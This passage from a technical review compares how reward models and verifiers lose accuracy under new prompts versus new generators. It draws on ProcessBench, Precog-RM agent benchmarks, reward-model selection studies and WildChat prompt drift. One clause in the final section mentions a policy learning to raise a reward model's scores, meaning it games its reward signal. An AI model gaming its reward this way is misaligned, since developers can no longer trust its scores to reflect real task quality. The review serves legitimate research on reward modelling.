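These drops reflect both unfamiliarity and difficulty. The four best general-purpose language models in the comparison, which had no special training on labelled steps, lost between 9.6 and 17.4 points over the same change of questions. The Qwen reward model lost 18.3 points, only slightly more than the top of that range, so much of its loss may come from difficulty alone. Skywork's loss of 32.6 points is harder to explain that way. QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, had the highest average score, 71.5, as one would expect if judging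 a solution requires solving part of the problem.

New questions don't always cause such losses. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced PRM800K, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues tested their process reward model on 224 new questions from recent science and mathematics exams. It still selected correct solutions more often than a majority vote or a reward model that scored whole solutions. The researchers described the shift as modest, and many of the exam questions were probably no harder than the competition problems in MATH. The process reward model may have lost some accuracy even though it beat both alternatives, but it clearly remained useful on questions and subjects outside its training data.

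Lightman and colleagues' result and the ProcessBench figures are compatible if a reward model's accuracy depends on whether it can follow the reasoning. A new school-level chemistry question may be easier to judge than an olympiad problem in a familiar branch of mathematics.

### Difficulty and the strength of the generator

*Variation in Verification* (2025) uses language models as verifiers that accept or reject a response, and varies problem difficulty and generator strength separately. It reports the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of wrong responses that it rejects.

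Verifiers recognized more of the correct responses on easier problems, but their ability to catch errors did not vary predictably with difficulty. It depended mainly on the generator, because stronger generators made mistakes that were harder to find.

Both changes can therefore harm a reward model, in different ways. Suppose a verifier judges a correct and a wrong response to the same problem independently, and chooses at random when it gives both the same verdict. It then picks the correct response with probability

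accuracy = (TPR + TNR)/2

In an invented example, a reward model with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70% has an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy falls to 65% if harder problems lower the TPR to 60%, or if a stronger generator instead lowers the TNR to 40% on the original problems. Neither shift therefore has to be worse in a technical subject.

The ProcessBench results fit the finding about error detection less well. From MATH to Omni-MATH, the share of faulty solutions in which the Qwen reward model found the first error fell from 48.0% to 29.8%, while the share of correct solutions it accepted fell only from 90.1% to 86.3%. For RetrievalPRM, both rates fell by about 13 or 14 points. However, ProcessBench gives credit on a faulty solution only if the model identifies the first wrong step, which becomes harder as solutions grow longer, even if the model detects wrong solutions equally well.

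*Variation in Verification* found that language models that are better at solving problems are generally better verifiers. The relationship was linear for problems of medium difficulty and less regular for easy and hard ones. A more capable base model should therefore help with harder questions, though not by a constant amount.

### Agents on unseen benchmarks

The clearest case where new tasks reduce a reward model's performance more than a new generator does comes from agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as looking up a customer's order and then issuing a refund. In *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026), the model Precog-RM predicts whether an agent's attempt at a task succeeded.

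Precog-RM converts each action, and each reply from the agent's environment, into an embedding. A small transformer network then turns the whole sequence into a single vector, z. For each new task, Precog-RM also needs a few attempts with known outcomes, normally four successes and four failures. It averages the vectors of the successes to get c_pass and those of the failures to get c_fail, and compares the new attempt's distance, d, from each:

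P(success) = e^(−d(z, c_pass)) / (e^(−d(z, c_pass)) + e^(−d(z, c_fail)))

An attempt at a distance of 1 from the average success and 2 from the average failure gets a probability of 0.73.

Gill and colleagues used three benchmarks: τ²-Bench (customer service), BFCLv3 (calling software functions) and AgentClinic (diagnosing simulated patients). Three policies, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini, made 50 attempts at each task. The researchers kept only tasks on which a policy sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and always tested Precog-RM on tasks that were not in its training data.

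They calculate the AUROC separately for each task, so it is equivalent to accuracy on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt.

After training on one policy's attempts, Precog-RM had a mean AUROC of about 0.86 on that policy and 0.795 on the other two. Training on two policies raised the mean AUROC on the third to 0.835. The extra policy added no new tasks, so the improvement must have come from training on more than one policy's attempts.

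New benchmarks hurt performance more. All three policies in the table supplied training attempts, and bold figures are for benchmarks absent from training.

| Training benchmarks | τ²-Bench | BFCLv3 | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 0.923 | **0.745** | **0.619** |
| BFCLv3 | **0.763** | 0.879 | **0.617** |
| AgentClinic | **0.796** | **0.777** | 0.793 |
| τ²-Bench and BFCLv3 | 0.919 | 0.872 | **0.623** |
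| τ²-Bench and AgentClinic | 0.915 | **0.763** | 0.793 |
| BFCLv3 and AgentClinic | **0.816** | 0.869 | 0.798 |
| All three | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

For models trained on a single benchmark, the mean falls from 0.865 on that benchmark to 0.720 on the others, more than twice the drop from a new policy. Adding a second training benchmark raises the mean on the remaining one only to 0.734.

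Every bold figure is also lower than the figure for an untrained network with random weights that received the same labelled attempts, so training on the wrong benchmark was worse than not training at all. In a smaller experiment with one run per setting, mean AUROC on the other benchmarks fell from 0.716 after 800 rounds of training on τ²-Bench to 0.687 after 4,000 and 0.661 after 8,000, while results on τ²-Bench itself hardly changed.

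Shifts shared by all attempts at a task cancel out in Precog-RM, much as they do in pairwise training. If a new task moves the vectors of all its attempts by the same amount, c_pass and c_fail move too, so the distances stay the same. The losses on new benchmarks must therefore come from a change in how successes differ from failures. For example, success in customer service may depend on calling the right function with the right order number, whereas in AgentClinic it depends on the diagnosis.

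The tasks within each benchmark were new too, yet Precog-RM did well on them. It had trouble with new kinds of task.

A new benchmark is probably a larger change than a new policy. The three policies used the same tools and environments, whereas a new benchmark replaced the tools, the environment's replies and the test of success. It also changed the responses, since an agent questioning a patient acts differently from one handling a return. Changing the benchmark still counts as prompt shift, but unfamiliar responses may have caused part of the loss.

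Precog-RM also differs from an ordinary reward model because it learns from successes and failures instead of preferences, and it needs labelled attempts at every task it scores. It failed on a new benchmark even though those labels should have made the benchmark easier to handle. But a large reward model that started from a general language model might have learned enough about medicine and software to do better than a small network trained on a few hundred tasks.

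The transfer between policies was good enough for practical use. Gill and colleagues gave Precog-RM labelled attempts from the larger Qwen model to start from, then used it to stop a smaller Qwen model's attempts early during reinforcement learning on τ²-Bench's retail tasks. This saved 47.3% of the computation. The trained policy passed 31.9% of the test tasks, compared with 35.0% after normal training and 20.8% before any training.

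### Benchmark accuracy as a guide to policy training

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, whose prompts may differ from the ones they will use to train a policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback. They treated another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth, using it both to measure how much each policy improved and to label the test pairs.

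They then compared each policy's improvement with its reward model's accuracy on 500 of the training prompts and on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. The rank correlations below are calculated from their figures. A correlation of 1 would mean that more accurate reward models always trained better policies, and −1 would mean that they always trained worse ones.

| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
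|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.18 |

RewardBench 2 was the worse guide for all four policies. Shang and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate reward models on prompts close to those they will use for policy training. Even on the training prompts, accuracy was a poor guide. With only 13 reward models, chance often produces correlations as large as 0.3 in either direction, so none of the correlations for the training prompts, except perhaps the last, is clearly different from zero.

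The practical difference was smaller than you would expect from the correlations. Choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2 would have given the four policies 72%, 76%, 75% and 94% of the best available improvement. Choosing by accuracy on the training prompts would have given them 74%, 82%, 84% and 97%.

The two tests also differ in more than their prompts. RewardBench 2 has its own responses, and its questions often come with one good response and several worse ones. ArmoRM labelled both sets, so a change of annotators can't explain the result, but ArmoRM may be less reliable on RewardBench 2. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model's ranking on one set of examples may not hold on another, but weaker evidence that the prompts are responsible.

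### How far real prompts drift

Moving from customer service to medical diagnosis is an extreme change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines how much prompts change in ordinary use. It analyses WildChat, a collection of about a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. It compares prompts from different periods, from different cities and states, and from users who had joined at different times or sent different numbers of requests.

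Their main measure, MAUVE, groups prompts with similar embeddings and compares how often prompts from two samples fall into each group. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a low score means a large difference. The researchers also fine-tuned language models on prompts and responses from one period, group or region and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged their responses against those of a model whose training data included the test period, group or region.

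| Difference between samples | Average MAUVE | Model with shifted training data lost | Model with shifted training data won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | | |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Prompts drifted substantially within about a year, and more as the time between samples grew. Later prompts tended to be longer and to give more explicit formatting instructions. This drift could affect a reward model, because a response that ignores such an instruction may look good when judged without the prompt.

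The differences between regions may be partly due to language. Seegmiller and Preum meant to include only English prompts, but one of their examples from Paris is in French. Heavy users also tended to send the same template repeatedly, so a few of them could make a region's prompts look unusual. The shifted samples were close to random ones by another measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a language model predicts the text.

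The win and loss rates are for language models that write responses, so they don't measure how much accuracy a reward model loses. A MAUVE score alone also doesn't predict harm. Prompts differed slightly less between types of user than between periods, yet the models lost about twice as often in the comparison between types of user. This may be partly because both models in the comparison over time had trained on the earlier months, so their training data overlapped.

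Nobody appears to have measured a reward model's accuracy across these splits with the generator held fixed. Such a test would show how many points a year of ordinary drift lowers that accuracy.

### When to expect each ordering

New prompts are likely to reduce a reward model's accuracy more when choosing the better response requires reasoning or knowledge that the model lacks, or when success in the new subject looks different from success in the old one. A reward model trained on customer service and used for medical diagnosis would have both problems. The risk is greater if the training data covers many generators but few subjects, since adding a second policy to Precog-RM's training data helped much more on new policies than adding a second benchmark helped on new benchmarks.

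New responses are likely to reduce the reward model's performance more than new questions do when the model handles the new questions about as well as the old ones and the better response is better in ways visible in the text, such as clarity. This was true of most of the summaries that LeVine and colleagues translated. New responses are also likely to do more harm than new questions when one generator wrote all the training pairs, or when a policy is learning to raise the reward model's scores. The same can happen in mathematics if a much stronger generator makes mistakes that are harder to find.

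A reward model can still be useful on tasks that look new. CodeScaler, for instance, was trained on Python programs and still helped to select programs in Java and C++. But a reward model may fail on a harder problem in the same language, even if the problem looks familiar.

A developer can check which case applies by labelling two small sets of response pairs, one with the old generator's responses to new questions and the other with the new generator's responses to old questions. In a technical subject, sorting the new questions by how often a strong model solves them also helps. If the reward model's accuracy falls only on the hard questions, it probably needs a more capable base model, and extra labels on questions of ordinary difficulty may do little. If accuracy also falls on easy questions from the new subject, labels from that subject are the better remedy.
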